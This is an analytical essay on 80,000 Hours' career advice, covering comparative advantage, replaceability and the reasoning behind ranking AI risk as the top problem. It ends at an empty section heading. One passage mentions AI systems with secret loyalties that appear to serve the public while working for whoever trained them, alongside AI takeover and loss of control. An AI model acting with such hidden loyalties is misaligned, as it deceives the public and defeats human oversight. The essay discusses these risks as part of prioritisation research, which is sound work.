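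80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* has an example in which comparing relative skill gives the wrong answer. Carlie would contribute 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would contribute 1 in research or 4 in outreach. If there is one post of each kind, Dave should do research, because the total is then 7 + 1 = 8 rather than 2 + 4 = 6. Comparing relative skill would put him in outreach, because he is 57% as productive as Carlie there and only 50% as productive in research. Economics textbooks compare ratios because countries that trade cloth for wine can divide their labour in any proportion. A person usually fills one whole post, so we have to compare totals.

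80,000 Hours thinks comparative advantage matters when people with shared goals are filling roles that are limited in number or depend on each other, as events and marketing do. It matters only if those people also respond to one another's choices and their mix of skills doesn't match what the group needs. In a group that needs equal numbers in research and operations, everyone can go by individual fit if half suit each, but if 70% suit research, some of them should consider operations. Individual fit is also enough for someone whose choice won't affect anyone else's, and probably in very large job markets, where adding one person hardly changes the value of adding another.

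Even within a community, 80,000 Hours recommends starting with the job where a person would do most good on her own, and departing from it only on good evidence. To know her comparative advantage, she would need to know how well everyone else would do in every job. The comparison is easiest between two people who know each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a man called Matt both considered running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, though he might have done more good by earning if he had been choosing alone.

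Such cases may be unusual. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that two people rarely face the same two jobs with no other candidates, and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps. Another post, *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, says people often make the mistake of comparing themselves only with their friends. Someone whose friends are all better at starting projects may still be one of the few people in the wider community who can do it.

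Hiring managers can provide better evidence. 80,000 Hours suggests asking them how large an annual donation they would accept in place of the applicant's work, and how she compares with the next-best candidate. Shortages and gluts of talent are also evidence. For example, effective altruism attracts so many good philosophers that the bar for a philosophy post is very high, even though the community needs philosophical research.

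### The portfolio view

The same reasoning applies to a whole community choosing among causes. The members treat their careers as a portfolio, asking how many people should work on each problem and who should move to get closer to those numbers, rather than each asking which problem is best. Ideally, someone would list every role and every person and find the best match. 80,000 Hours says this is impossible in practice, because nobody knows the ideal allocation and not everyone is willing to move. The best job for a person now may also differ from her job in the ideal allocation. If a group should have five researchers and five operations staff but has nine researchers and one operations manager, even a natural researcher might do more good in operations.

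Diminishing returns justify spreading people across problems only if the gaps between problems are fairly small. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people do research on keeping AI under control and aligned with what people want. If a newcomer to that field does three times as much good as on some other problem, and returns are logarithmic, the field would have to grow to 3,000 people before a newcomer would do equal good on either problem. A community with a few thousand people to place could manage that. With a 100-fold gap, the field would have to grow to 100,000.

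Other reasons for spreading out still hold when the gap is large. The ranking may be wrong, and people's skills differ. 80,000 Hours also thinks it valuable to have a couple of people in each major area who can advise everyone else and keep links with other communities, though those first few provide much of the benefit. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a post by a contractor who was about to join the staff, argues that most people's best options are outside explicitly effective altruist organisations and tells readers to use the advice to find the best career for them.

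### A great job on a lesser problem

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, puts three problems nearly tied at the top: loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank below them. But it says an "amazing opportunity" on a second-tier issue is better than a mediocre one on a top issue.

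That is hard to reconcile with the same chapter's claims that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact by over 100 times, and that work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as impactful as work on one of the best global health programmes. Suppose a mediocre AI job does a third as much good as a typical one. To do more good than that, a global health job would have to be more than 33 times as good as a typical job at one of those programmes. Fit will rarely make that much difference if even the most promising applicants for a complex job can expect to be only about 40% better than average. Most of the difference would have to come from leverage, such as a real chance to redirect a government's health budget.

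The statement is easier to defend if the 100-fold estimate is too high. The previous section explained why large estimated gaps should shrink, and under its assumptions a factor of 100 becomes about ten. The global health job would then need to be only a little over three times as good as a typical one, and good fit and somewhat more leverage could make up that difference. The chapter also doesn't claim a 100-fold gap between every top problem and every second-tier one.

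Mediocre work may also be worth far less than a third of typical work. 80,000 Hours says that it would never recommend a high-impact job that someone would be bad at, and that people who burn out won't have much impact even on a very pressing problem. This advice is stricter than the multiplicative formula, under which a large enough gap between problems can outweigh poor fit. But the formula counts everything a weak recruit produces as her contribution, and if she takes the place of a better candidate, her real contribution may be negative.

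## What would happen if you did not take the job?

When someone takes a job that a slightly worse candidate would otherwise have filled, most of the good she does in it would have happened anyway. This replaceability argument was one of the key ideas in 80,000 Hours' early advice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a graduate who would save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if she turned hers down, someone slightly less efficient would take it and perhaps save nine. Her taking the job therefore saves one extra life a week.

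MacAskill used the argument to support taking a well-paid job and donating, since whoever took the job instead would probably give little away. He guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good this way, but replaceability accounts for only a factor of two. The rest comes from paying for two charity workers instead of one, and from funding a charity that is ten times as cost-effective.

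MacAskill's example leaves out what the other candidate would do without the job. If that candidate would save three lives a week somewhere else, the graduate adds four a week by taking the job, rather than one. MacAskill accepts in a footnote that real cases can be considerably more complex.

### The good done by one more doctor

In *How many lives does a doctor save?*, the British doctor Gregory Lewis (2015) estimates how much good his own profession does. He credits medicine with seven extra years of healthy life for each person in the UK. Dividing the total among the country's 172,000 doctors gives each of them 2,552 years, or about 90 lives, over a career. But an extra doctor achieves less than the average one because returns diminish. After comparing countries with different numbers of doctors in three ways, Lewis settled on an estimate of about 760 years of healthy life for one more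 medical career.

When more people are willing to be doctors, pay falls slightly and hospitals can afford to hire a few more. Todd estimated that each newcomer raises the number of doctors by 0.6 and displaces 0.4 of a doctor. If the displaced doctors would have been 55% as productive as the average doctor, an average newcomer is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.55, or about 0.8 of an extra doctor. That comes to 600 years of healthy life, or about 20 lives.

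The 0.6 looks like a slip. Todd assumed that a 1% fall in pay makes hospitals hire 0.5% more doctors and makes 0.75% of doctors leave. The newcomer's share of a new post should then be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4, which lowers the final estimate to about 510 years.

Lewis's updated figures are much lower. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, he starts from an average of about 70 lives per career. Judging by the differences between countries, one more doctor in a place like the UK prevents the loss of about five years of healthy life for each year worked, or about seven lives over a career. Richer countries have both more doctors and healthier people for other reasons, and allowing for wealth, education and similar factors halved the estimate again. The remaining effect wasn't statistically significant. He then took off more for the work of nurses and other staff, and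 for the fixed number of medical school places, and guessed that a career saves one or two lives. (A more formal paper, Lewis's *How much good does a doctor do?*, has a range of 3 to 15 healthy years for each year worked, so the guess may be several times too low.)

Only the correction for medical school places accounts for replaceability in MacAskill's sense, and Lewis thinks it cuts the estimate by at least half. The fall from 70 lives to seven comes from diminishing returns. When Lewis left clinical work, his colleagues took over the most important things he would have done and dropped the least important parts of their own work.

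Replaceability also depends on when someone decides. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) points out that a student who enters medical school takes one of a fixed number of places and adds almost no doctors. A qualified doctor who stays in the profession probably adds about half of one. The article extends the reasoning to other jobs:

| Type of job | Extra posts per newcomer |
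|---|---|
| Professions with a cap on entry, such as UK barristers | Close to 0 |
| Banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 |
| Specialised employers who struggle to find anyone suitable | Close to 1 |

Bankers can easily move to other industries when pay falls, so a newcomer to banking mostly displaces someone else. Charity workers tend to stay because they care about the work, so the lower pay mostly lets charities hire more people. These estimates come from theory, since economists have few good measurements for single industries.

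### How 80,000 Hours revised the argument

In July 2015, Todd apologised for how the organisation had presented replaceability. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), he still considers the argument sound but says people were drawing the wrong conclusions from it. Some decided that a job at a good charity would achieve almost nothing, and others that a harmful job would do almost no harm. The argument shows that a person's real impact is smaller than it looks, but not by how much. The employer might find nobody else, the next candidate might be much worse, or that candidate, if turned down, might do something useful elsewhere. Todd worried that the early advice had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

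In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd guessed that the effects on pay and hiring cut a person's impact by about half on average. He thought the uncertainty about how good the organisation is and how well the person fits mattered more, so he advised people to concentrate on those questions.

A better reason for setting replaceability aside is that a discount applied equally to every option can't change their order. If the discount is half, two jobs that seem to be worth 100 and 30 become worth 50 and 15. The order changes only if the options differ more in replaceability than in apparent value, as they might if one job is in a profession with a fixed number of places and the other is with an employer that can't fill its posts.

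### Working through one decision

Suppose a woman would produce 100 units of good in a job. The next candidate would produce 80 there, but if she takes the job he will go elsewhere and produce 15. Her own best alternative is worth 30. The net gain from accepting is

$$100 - 80 + 15 - 30 = 5$$

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the employer would otherwise leave the post empty. In that case she displaces nobody and the gain is 100 − 30 = 70. The expected gain is then

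$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 70 = 24.5$$

Every further ten percentage points adds 6.5. The answer is also sensitive to the other guesses, because it is a small difference between large numbers. She would do more good by declining if the next candidate would certainly get the job and would produce 90 instead of 80.

The sum counts the next candidate's 15 as a pure gain, but he may displace someone too. Todd's (2012) thesis on replaceability, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect. Suppose a third person would otherwise have taken his new job and produced 12 in it, but now produces 4 somewhere else. Freeing the next candidate then adds only 15 − 12 + 4 = 7, and the woman's net gain falls from 5 to −3.

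The same correction applies to her own alternative. If she took it, she might displace someone who would have produced 25 there and would produce 10 elsewhere, so it is worth 30 − 25 + 10 = 15. With both corrections, accepting the original job gains 100 − 80 + 7 − 15 = 12. Following the chain for only one option biases the answer.

Some employers create a post for an exceptional applicant, or hire everyone above a certain standard. She then displaces nobody, so the gain is 70. Todd says that fast-growing organisations can hire like this for years, limited mainly by their managers' time. If so, each recruit takes up some of that time and may delay the next hire, so 70 is probably too high.

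Todd also noticed that two of the complications work against each other. Taking the job either frees a good second candidate to do something else or fills a post that would have stayed empty. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, objected that freeing someone achieves little when there are no other good posts. Todd agreed, but said the candidate could at least take an ordinary job and donate. In the example, the woman's gain is 70 if the next candidate would do just as much good elsewhere, and −10 if he would do none. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the field is short of people or posts.

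### How good is the next candidate?

A larger pool of applicants can make the best one easier or harder to replace, depending on how ability is distributed. Robert Wiblin tested this with simulated applicants in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply. If it follows a log-normal distribution, with a long upper tail like that of incomes, the gap can grow if ability varies enough, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional.

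Wiblin was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. He also warned that exceptionally able people may not apply, and that employers' mistakes in judging applicants narrow the gap between the person hired and the runner-up. The gap matters less when an employer hires several people at once. In his log-normal model, the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the difference between the first and second.

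The figures in the previous section suggest that the gap is usually small. If 100 people apply for a complex job, their ability follows a normal distribution, and the employer relies on structured interviews, the top scorer would on average be about 51% more productive than the average applicant, and the second about 43%. The second choice would therefore produce about 95% as much as the first. If the employer could measure ability perfectly, the second choice would still produce about 92% as much, or roughly 85% if ability had a long upper tail with the same overall spread.

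Todd thinks it "wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one, and says hiring rounds sometimes show large differences. However, employers measure those differences with the same imperfect interviews and tests, so part of any large lead is probably luck. With a second choice at 95, the gain in the original example becomes −10. A job offer is still good evidence that someone is the best applicant, but it isn't much evidence that she is far better than the second choice.

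### Applicants and vacancies in AI risk work

People who want to work on AI risk hear that the field urgently needs them, but many can't get in. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to its author's unpublished research. It still forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such fellowships in 2026. That is at least twice 80,000 Hours' estimate of the number of researchers working on keeping AI under control. Some fellows will go back to university or into other work, but the field would have to grow very fast to employ most of the rest.

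A 3% acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that the field has too many people. Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026) reports that Deel, a payroll company, hired 2,900 people from 1.3 million applications in 2025, or about 0.2%. One person may send dozens of applications, so there are far fewer applicants than applications.

Todd made a similar point in 2020. He said employers typically accept between 1% and 10% of applicants, and that a field with a serious shortage of skills might accept 6% where another accepts 2%. Most applications would fail in either field, but if each application's outcome is independent, someone would need about 11 applications for an even chance of a job in the first field and about 34 in the second.

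Figures on unfilled vacancies would be more useful, because the calculation above depends heavily on the chance that a post stays empty. Nobody seems to have published a count of unfilled vacancies in AI risk work, or a reliable average number of applicants per permanent post. Until someone does, applicants have to guess a figure, such as 30%, for each employer.

Employers can report a shortage while rejecting nearly every applicant, because they are short of people with particular experience. Suppose an organisation wants three people who can each lead a research project. It receives 300 applications, but only two of the applicants have the experience. It hires both and rejects the other 298, so more than 99% of applicants are turned down and one post is still empty.

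Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, gave a similar explanation in February 2026. He was replying to a poster in the EA Forum thread *80,000 Hours says we need more people* who asked why strong candidates couldn't find roles. Barnes said that applicants often have great credentials but lack the particular skills and knowledge of the field that a job requires. He added that a problem may need more people even when the organisations working on it don't have the managers to take them on.

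The poster's complaint still has some force. He thought that if most people will end up donating, volunteering or doing independent research, advisers should say so more plainly. A graduate planning her career needs to know whether there are jobs for more people, not just whether more people would help. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, an older EA Forum post, describes highly qualified people whom every organisation had rejected while employers reported a shortage of talent in surveys.

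Employers may cause some of the shortage themselves. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* blames a lack of specialist recruiters, since the people who run hiring rounds often do it as a sideline. In 2020, Todd pointed to a lack of training capacity. He said effective altruism had nothing like Teach For America, which could take in a thousand people and put them to useful work.

For these reasons, replaceability varies greatly between applicants. A recent graduate who gets a junior research post has probably beaten someone almost as good, who may not find similar work. Suppose she would produce 100 in the post and 30 elsewhere, while the next candidate would produce 95 in the post and 5 elsewhere. The net gain from her taking the post is 100 − 95 + 5 − 30 = −20. If an experienced manager turns down a post, there may be a 50% chance that it stays empty and a 50% chance that it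 goes to someone who would produce 60 there and 15 elsewhere. If the manager would also produce 100 in the post and 30 elsewhere, the net gain from taking it is 100 − 0.5 × (60 − 15) − 30 = 47.5. A manager who can supervise new staff may also create posts for graduates.

None of this is a strong reason not to apply. Applying takes some time but displaces nobody until the employer makes an offer. Todd suggests that the applicant then ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her. The employer may flatter her, but it knows who came second and whether it would reopen the search.

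### Harmful jobs that someone else would do

People have also used replaceability to defend taking a harmful job. An early 80,000 Hours post, *The replaceability effect*, applied it to banking, and the same reasoning comes up in the dispute about jobs at companies that build advanced AI.

MacAskill's paper uses the example of an engineer who joins a petrochemical company to donate much of her salary. If she refused, someone else would do the work, probably someone less concerned about emissions. As long as the company emits no more with her than it would with her replacement, her decision makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off. A financial trader is a harder case, because her trades may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill argues that because she doesn't intend the harm, the job can still be justified if she does less harm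 than her replacement would or if her donations do far more good. He excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing.

He tests the argument against the case of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. The case shows that working for an immoral organisation isn't always wrong. But Schindler was in charge, whereas an ordinary employee who deliberately worked badly might lose her job.

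MacAskill assumes that the engineer replaces another worker one for one, but, as with the doctors, her willingness to work may slightly enlarge the industry. Suppose a typical worker does 100 units of harm and she would do 80. If her arrival adds 0.4 of a post, she displaces 0.6 of a typical worker, which prevents 60 units of harm. She does 80 herself, so she adds 20 overall, even though she is more careful than her colleagues. An able person may also do more harm than her replacement would, because she is better at the work that causes it.

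Some moral objections hold even if she is perfectly replaceable. Todd observes that most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results forbid harming someone who would have been harmed anyway. For example, if a hitman is about to shoot a man, it is still wrong for someone else to shoot the victim first.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man called George, who is morally opposed to chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he declines, a more zealous person will take it and speed up production. Williams thought George's integrity still gave him a strong reason to refuse, but he didn't think such reasons are always decisive. In another of his examples, a man called Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would die anyway, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

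MacAskill grants that George has a reason to refuse, but doubts that it applies to most graduates, who often have no deep commitment against oil or finance. A climate campaigner does have such a commitment, but he thinks it may rest on a mistake if the job would let her do more for the climate. He compares her to Friedrich Engels, who hated working at a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx. This reply works if the campaigner's concern is total emissions. If she objects to taking part in the business herself, she hasn't made a mistake, and her objection stands whatever her replacement would do.

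The job may also change her. MacAskill accepts that people who take work they find repugnant may burn out, and that well-paid colleagues may gradually persuade them to keep the money. Todd adds that a harmful job can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to do the same. She would avoid these effects on herself if someone else took the job, so she can't discount them as things that would have happened anyway.

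## How did AI risk come to be ranked first?

80,000 Hours started with global poverty and changed its mind several times before turning to AI. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd describes each change as a move to a bigger or more neglected problem. The same text is a chapter of the 2026 career guide, and its footnotes contain most of the figures behind the current ranking.

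### From global health to AI

The starting point in 2009 was global health. Someone on the US poverty line is about 20 times richer than the poorest 800 million people in the world. Yet the US spends about $1.7 trillion a year on welfare, while all countries together spend less than $200 billion on foreign aid.

Factory farming came next, because it affects far more individuals and gets far less money. Todd counts about a trillion animals a year, though his source's range of 400 billion to 3 trillion covers all the vertebrates people kill, including some for sport and research. Charities trying to end factory farming receive about $400 million a year, less than 1% of what Americans give to international development.

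Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute then introduced the founders to the case for longtermism. Future generations also looked neglected, because people who don't exist yet can't vote or buy anything. This turned the founders' attention to existential risks. Todd thinks engineered pandemics are a larger existential risk than climate change, though many people would rank climate change first. He thinks an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of people, and argues that even the 6°C of warming in the worst official scenarios would leave most of the Earth habitable. Climate projects receive about $1.6 trillion a year in finance of all kinds, while work on preventing the worst pandemics probably gets under $10 billion. 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, six years before COVID-19.

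80,000 Hours first blogged about AI in 2013 and ranked it first in 2016. That March, a Google DeepMind program mastered the board game Go, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted in 2014 would take about ten years. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours says many AI researchers then began to expect human-level AI within their lifetimes. But a program that only plays Go is narrow by Todd's own definition, so the result was evidence about how fast AI was progressing, not about whether anyone could build a general system. His case for ranking AI first is that a general system, which could learn any task, could also do AI research and so speed up its own improvement.

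Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) gives the current version of the argument in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. She argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, including science. This could transform society within years or decades, and such rapid change would bring several risks at once, some of them existential. Few people work on those risks, and she thinks more work would help. She accepts that bottlenecks may slow the transformation, but says even a 10% chance of a rapid one would justify preparing for it.

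### The early scores

The published lists don't follow this sequence exactly. 80,000 Hours released its first in January 2014, in 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014), and scored eleven causes from 1 to 5 on three factors. These are the top six, with the product of the scores added:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
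| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 31.5 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

80,000 Hours worked on the top two causes itself. It disclosed this conflict of interest and explained that it had chosen the work because it thought the causes were so promising.

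AI and pandemics shared one set of scores with asteroids and nuclear weapons, under the heading of global catastrophic risks. That group got a 5 for uncrowdedness, partly because the top foundations spent only 0.1% of their money on it, but a 2 for tractability because it was so unclear what would reduce the risks. Global health got a 5 for tractability, since randomised trials had shown that things like bed nets work.

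80,000 Hours told readers not to read much into the order and said that the numbers didn't correspond to any scale. Multiplying the numbers gives catastrophic risks a score only a third higher than that of global health.

By 2016, 80,000 Hours was scoring ten areas and ranked AI risk first and health in developing countries last, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*. The scores implied that AI risk was over 1,000 times more promising than health in developing countries.

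Much of this change probably came from new scoring rules. On the old scale of 1 to 5, one cause could score at most five times as high as another on any criterion. The new scales were the logarithmic ones described earlier, on which a two-point difference means a factor of ten. In the version that 80,000 Hours still publishes, they run up to 16 for scale, 12 for neglectedness and 8 for solvability, so a single criterion can separate two problems by a factor of thousands or millions. Neglectedness now depends on actual resources, so $10 million a year scores 8 and $1 billion scores 4. Solvability depends on the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve.

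In an early profile of AI risk under these rules, Wiblin gave it 27 points:

- 15 for scale, because he put the chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years at 1% to 10%
- 8 for neglectedness, because the field had $10 million of annual funding
- 4 for solvability, because he thought doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1%

In 80,000 Hours' conversion table, a score of 27 means that one more person reduces existential risk by about 0.0003%, or three chances in a million. The organisation advises against relying on these absolute figures and prefers to compare scores.

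A good part of AI risk's lead comes from the weight given to future generations. A scale score of 15 corresponds to removing a risk of about 3%. Counting only people alive today, removing it would save about 250 million lives. At 40 years each, spread over a century, that is 100 million years of healthy life a year, which scores 12. Losing three points would have cut AI risk's lead over global health from a thousandfold to about 30-fold.

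People who accepted the method could still disagree about the order. Replying to the scored table in *Best problems to work on?*, the researcher Anders Sandberg ranked nuclear war first among existential risks, biotechnology second and AI third. He put nuclear war first because it seemed the largest risk at the time. He added that AI might still come first for specialist research groups, which could do something about its neglect.

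80,000 Hours says it has ranked both AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016. But Effective Altruism Concepts lists only AI risk, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research as "recommended" areas that year, so pandemics may have joined the top group a little later. AI has stayed in the top group. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, 80,000 Hours published *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), its longest problem profile at the time.

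### The lists of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, the AI entry was mainly about systems that might develop goals at odds with human interests. On 26 June that year, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (80,000 Hours, 2025) announced a broader treatment of AI and two changes to the list's structure.

80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its ranking. The worry is that a company, government or army that controls advanced AI could use it to seize power and perhaps keep it for good. Its AI systems might even have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public while working for whoever trained them. An older entry on stable totalitarianism had covered a similar risk, but only as an emerging challenge. 80,000 Hours thought power grabs might deserve even more attention than a takeover by AI itself, because so few people worked on them. It also said the issue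 might turn out to be less pressing once more people had studied it.

The revision removed three "meta" problems: building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making, and global priorities research. The first and last are similar to the two causes at the top of the 2014 list. 80,000 Hours said it still valued work on these problems but had never known how to rank them against the problems that such work is supposed to help solve. It moved its advice on this work to its career reviews.

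Finally, it merged its separate lists into something closer to a single ranking and put nuclear weapons under great power conflict. It stressed that problems near the bottom, such as global health, were still far more pressing than what most people work on. The revision followed a change in the organisation's whole strategy, which the next section covers.

Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reproduces the list as it stood that January, with power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second, and engineered pandemics third. The second entry had a broader title by then, and *Narrations*, 80,000 Hours' podcast of its articles, had released a profile by Rose Hadshar under that title in December 2025.

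The 2026 guide keeps this order, though it treats the three as nearly tied. Todd adds that the right person might do even more good by pioneering a newer issue, such as the moral status of digital minds. By June 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' website listed such issues separately as "emerging priorities". Wild animal suffering, which the guide puts in its second tier, wasn't among the menu's core problems.

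### How many people work on AI risk?

AI risk ranks first partly because so few people work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 researchers work on keeping AI aligned and under control. It cites Stephen McAleese's September 2025 estimate of 600 full-time technical researchers in AI safety and 500 non-technical ones. Alignment and control are mostly technical work, so by McAleese's estimate the figure should be nearer 600.

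On the other hand, McAleese's count may be too low. 80,000 Hours pointed out in February 2026 that the count includes only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It estimated that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AI. This is its own estimate, given without a breakdown, and it covers more kinds of work than McAleese's count, so it isn't an independent check. The field is also growing quickly. If the forecast in the previous section is right, at least 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, though many may not stay in the field.

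If the true figure is 3,000, a newcomer does about a third as much good as the estimate of 1,000 implies. Even 3,000 people would be a small workforce. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has over 8,000.

The guide's figure for concentration of power is only tens of people. Its footnote cites a chart of economic history, apparently by mistake, so the figure has no source.

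The guide puts spending on alignment and control at $1 billion a year, compared with $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change. These are order-of-magnitude estimates of government and grant funding, and 80,000 Hours deliberately used high figures for AI and pandemics. Dividing $1 billion by McAleese's headcount of 1,100 gives about $900,000 per person. That seems like a lot even for researchers who need expensive computing, so the spending figure is probably too high, the headcount too low, or both.

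AI companies also work to make their products reliable for commercial reasons, and some of this work may reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours' scoring rules account for such indirect effort by lowering a problem's solvability score, not its neglectedness score.

Under those rules, the growth of the field should have lowered AI's score a lot. A rise in funding from $10 million to $1 billion cuts the neglectedness score from 8 to 4, and that change alone means a newcomer does a hundredth as much good, though the two funding figures may not cover quite the same work. Raising the estimate of the risk from 3% to 10% adds back one point. Unless the problem has become easier to solve, Wiblin's 27 would now be 24, meaning a newcomer does about a thirtieth as much good as before. AI could still come first, because its lead was so large, but the ranking now depends more on the size of the risk and on whether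 anyone can reduce it.

### Two claims of a hundredfold difference

The guide estimates that work on AI risk could have 100 times the impact of work on the best global health programmes. This builds on Todd's estimate that someone working on one of those programmes could have 100 times the impact of someone working on a typical social issue in the US.

The claim about global health multiplies two numbers:

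$$20 \times 5 = 100$$

The factor of 20 comes from the difference in incomes. Wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth about 20 times as much to someone with a twentieth of the income. Todd's figures are $15,650 for the US poverty line and about $1,000 for the world's poorest, a ratio of 16, but most of the 800 million live on less than $1,000.

The factor of 5 is for choosing the best health programmes. 80,000 Hours cites 2018 estimates by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. For $900, a deworming charity could do as much good as preventing a young child's death, while giving cash to poor people took $11,300 to do the same. Todd cut this ratio of about 13 to 5 to be conservative.

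He checks the result against health spending. Rich countries will pay over $1 million to save a life, and GiveWell has found charities that can do it for about $3,000, a difference of over 300 times. This gives the result some support, but the check isn't independent because both rely on GiveWell's estimates. The check also covers only short-run health benefits.

This compares the best programmes abroad with typical ones at home. According to a footnote, comparing the best with the best would give about 20 instead of 100, so someone who already works for an outstanding American charity has much less to gain by switching. With those limits, 100 seems a reasonable order of magnitude for donations. It is less certain for careers, because labour may be harder to redirect than money.

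The claim about AI risk starts from neglectedness. AI risk receives less than 1% as much money as global health, so if the two problems were equal in scale and equally solvable, and returns were logarithmic, extra work on AI would do about 100 times as much good. But they aren't equal. In the terms of the framework, the comparison is

$$\frac{\text{good done by extra AI work}}{\text{good done by extra health work}} = 100 \times \frac{\text{scale of AI risk}}{\text{scale of global health}} \times \frac{\text{solvability of AI risk}}{\text{solvability of global health}}$$

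The answer is 100 only if the two ratios on the right multiply to 1, so that AI's greater scale exactly makes up for its lower solvability. 80,000 Hours doesn't calculate either ratio. It says that a 10% chance of existential catastrophe is equivalent to about 800 million deaths even without counting future generations, that AI is less tractable than global health, and that we should be suspicious of very large differences. It calls the 100 an attempt to balance all these considerations. The figure is therefore a judgement, and it depends most on solvability because that input has the least evidence. If AI risk were ten times as large a problem as global health, but doubling the effort solved only a hundredth as large a share of it, the advantage would be 10.

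The two claims also overlap. The global health claim already includes a factor of five for choosing the best programmes, whereas the neglectedness calculation compares AI with global health as a whole. The estimate in the footnote is accordingly that extra work would be 100 times more effective "on average". If average health work is a fifth as effective as the best, AI work is only 20 times as effective as the best health work. Combining the two claims therefore makes AI work 2,000 times as effective as typical US social work, not 10,000 times, unless the AI work is itself well above average.

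### Eighty million lives

The guide's other well-known figure is the 80 million lives it counts as saved by making a threat to all of humanity 1% less likely, which is 1% of the world's 8 billion people. This is correct if "1%" means one percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9%. Reducing a 10% risk by 1% of itself, to 9.9%, would save 8 million. Wiblin used the second meaning in his profile when he guessed what doubling the effort would achieve.

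The figure also assumes that the catastrophe would kill everybody. Some outcomes that Todd counts as existential, such as humanity permanently losing control of its future, might leave many people alive.

The 80 million figure is the number of lives saved by lowering the risk by one percentage point, regardless of how hard that is to do. In 80,000 Hours' footnotes, Todd also estimates tractability. He finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could together lower the risk by that much. Each would then save 8,000 lives, perhaps 20 times as many as by donating to global health throughout a career. That implies about 400 lives per donor, or $1.2 million in donations at $3,000 a life. His most explicit calculation therefore gives a factor of 20, not 100, though he considers it low because it ignores future generations.

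The result is only as good as the one percentage point, for which he gives no derivation. The table shows how the comparison changes with smaller reductions:

| Reduction in risk by 10,000 people | Lives saved per person | Compared with 400 by donating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 8,000 | 20 times |
| 0.33 points | 2,600 | 6.5 times |
| 0.1 points | 800 | 2 times |
| 0.05 points | 400 | Equal |
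| 0.01 points | 80 | A fifth |

The second row uses Wiblin's old estimate of solvability. Growth from 1,000 people to 10,000 is 3.3 doublings, and if each doubling removes 1% of a 10% risk, the total reduction is about 0.33 percentage points. Todd therefore assumes that AI risk is about three times as solvable as 80,000 Hours estimated in that profile. He may be right, since researchers now have advanced systems to experiment on and many more concrete projects, but nobody can measure how solvable the problem is.

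The ranking also depends on how large the risk is. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours cites, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. If 10,000 people could remove a tenth of the risk, as Todd's figures imply, each would save 2,400 people alive today by the experts' estimate. By the superforecasters' estimate, each would save 300, slightly fewer than by donating. 80,000 Hours expects both groups would give higher estimates now, because AI has advanced so much since 2022.

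## What did 80,000 Hours change in 2025, and what has it asked for since?

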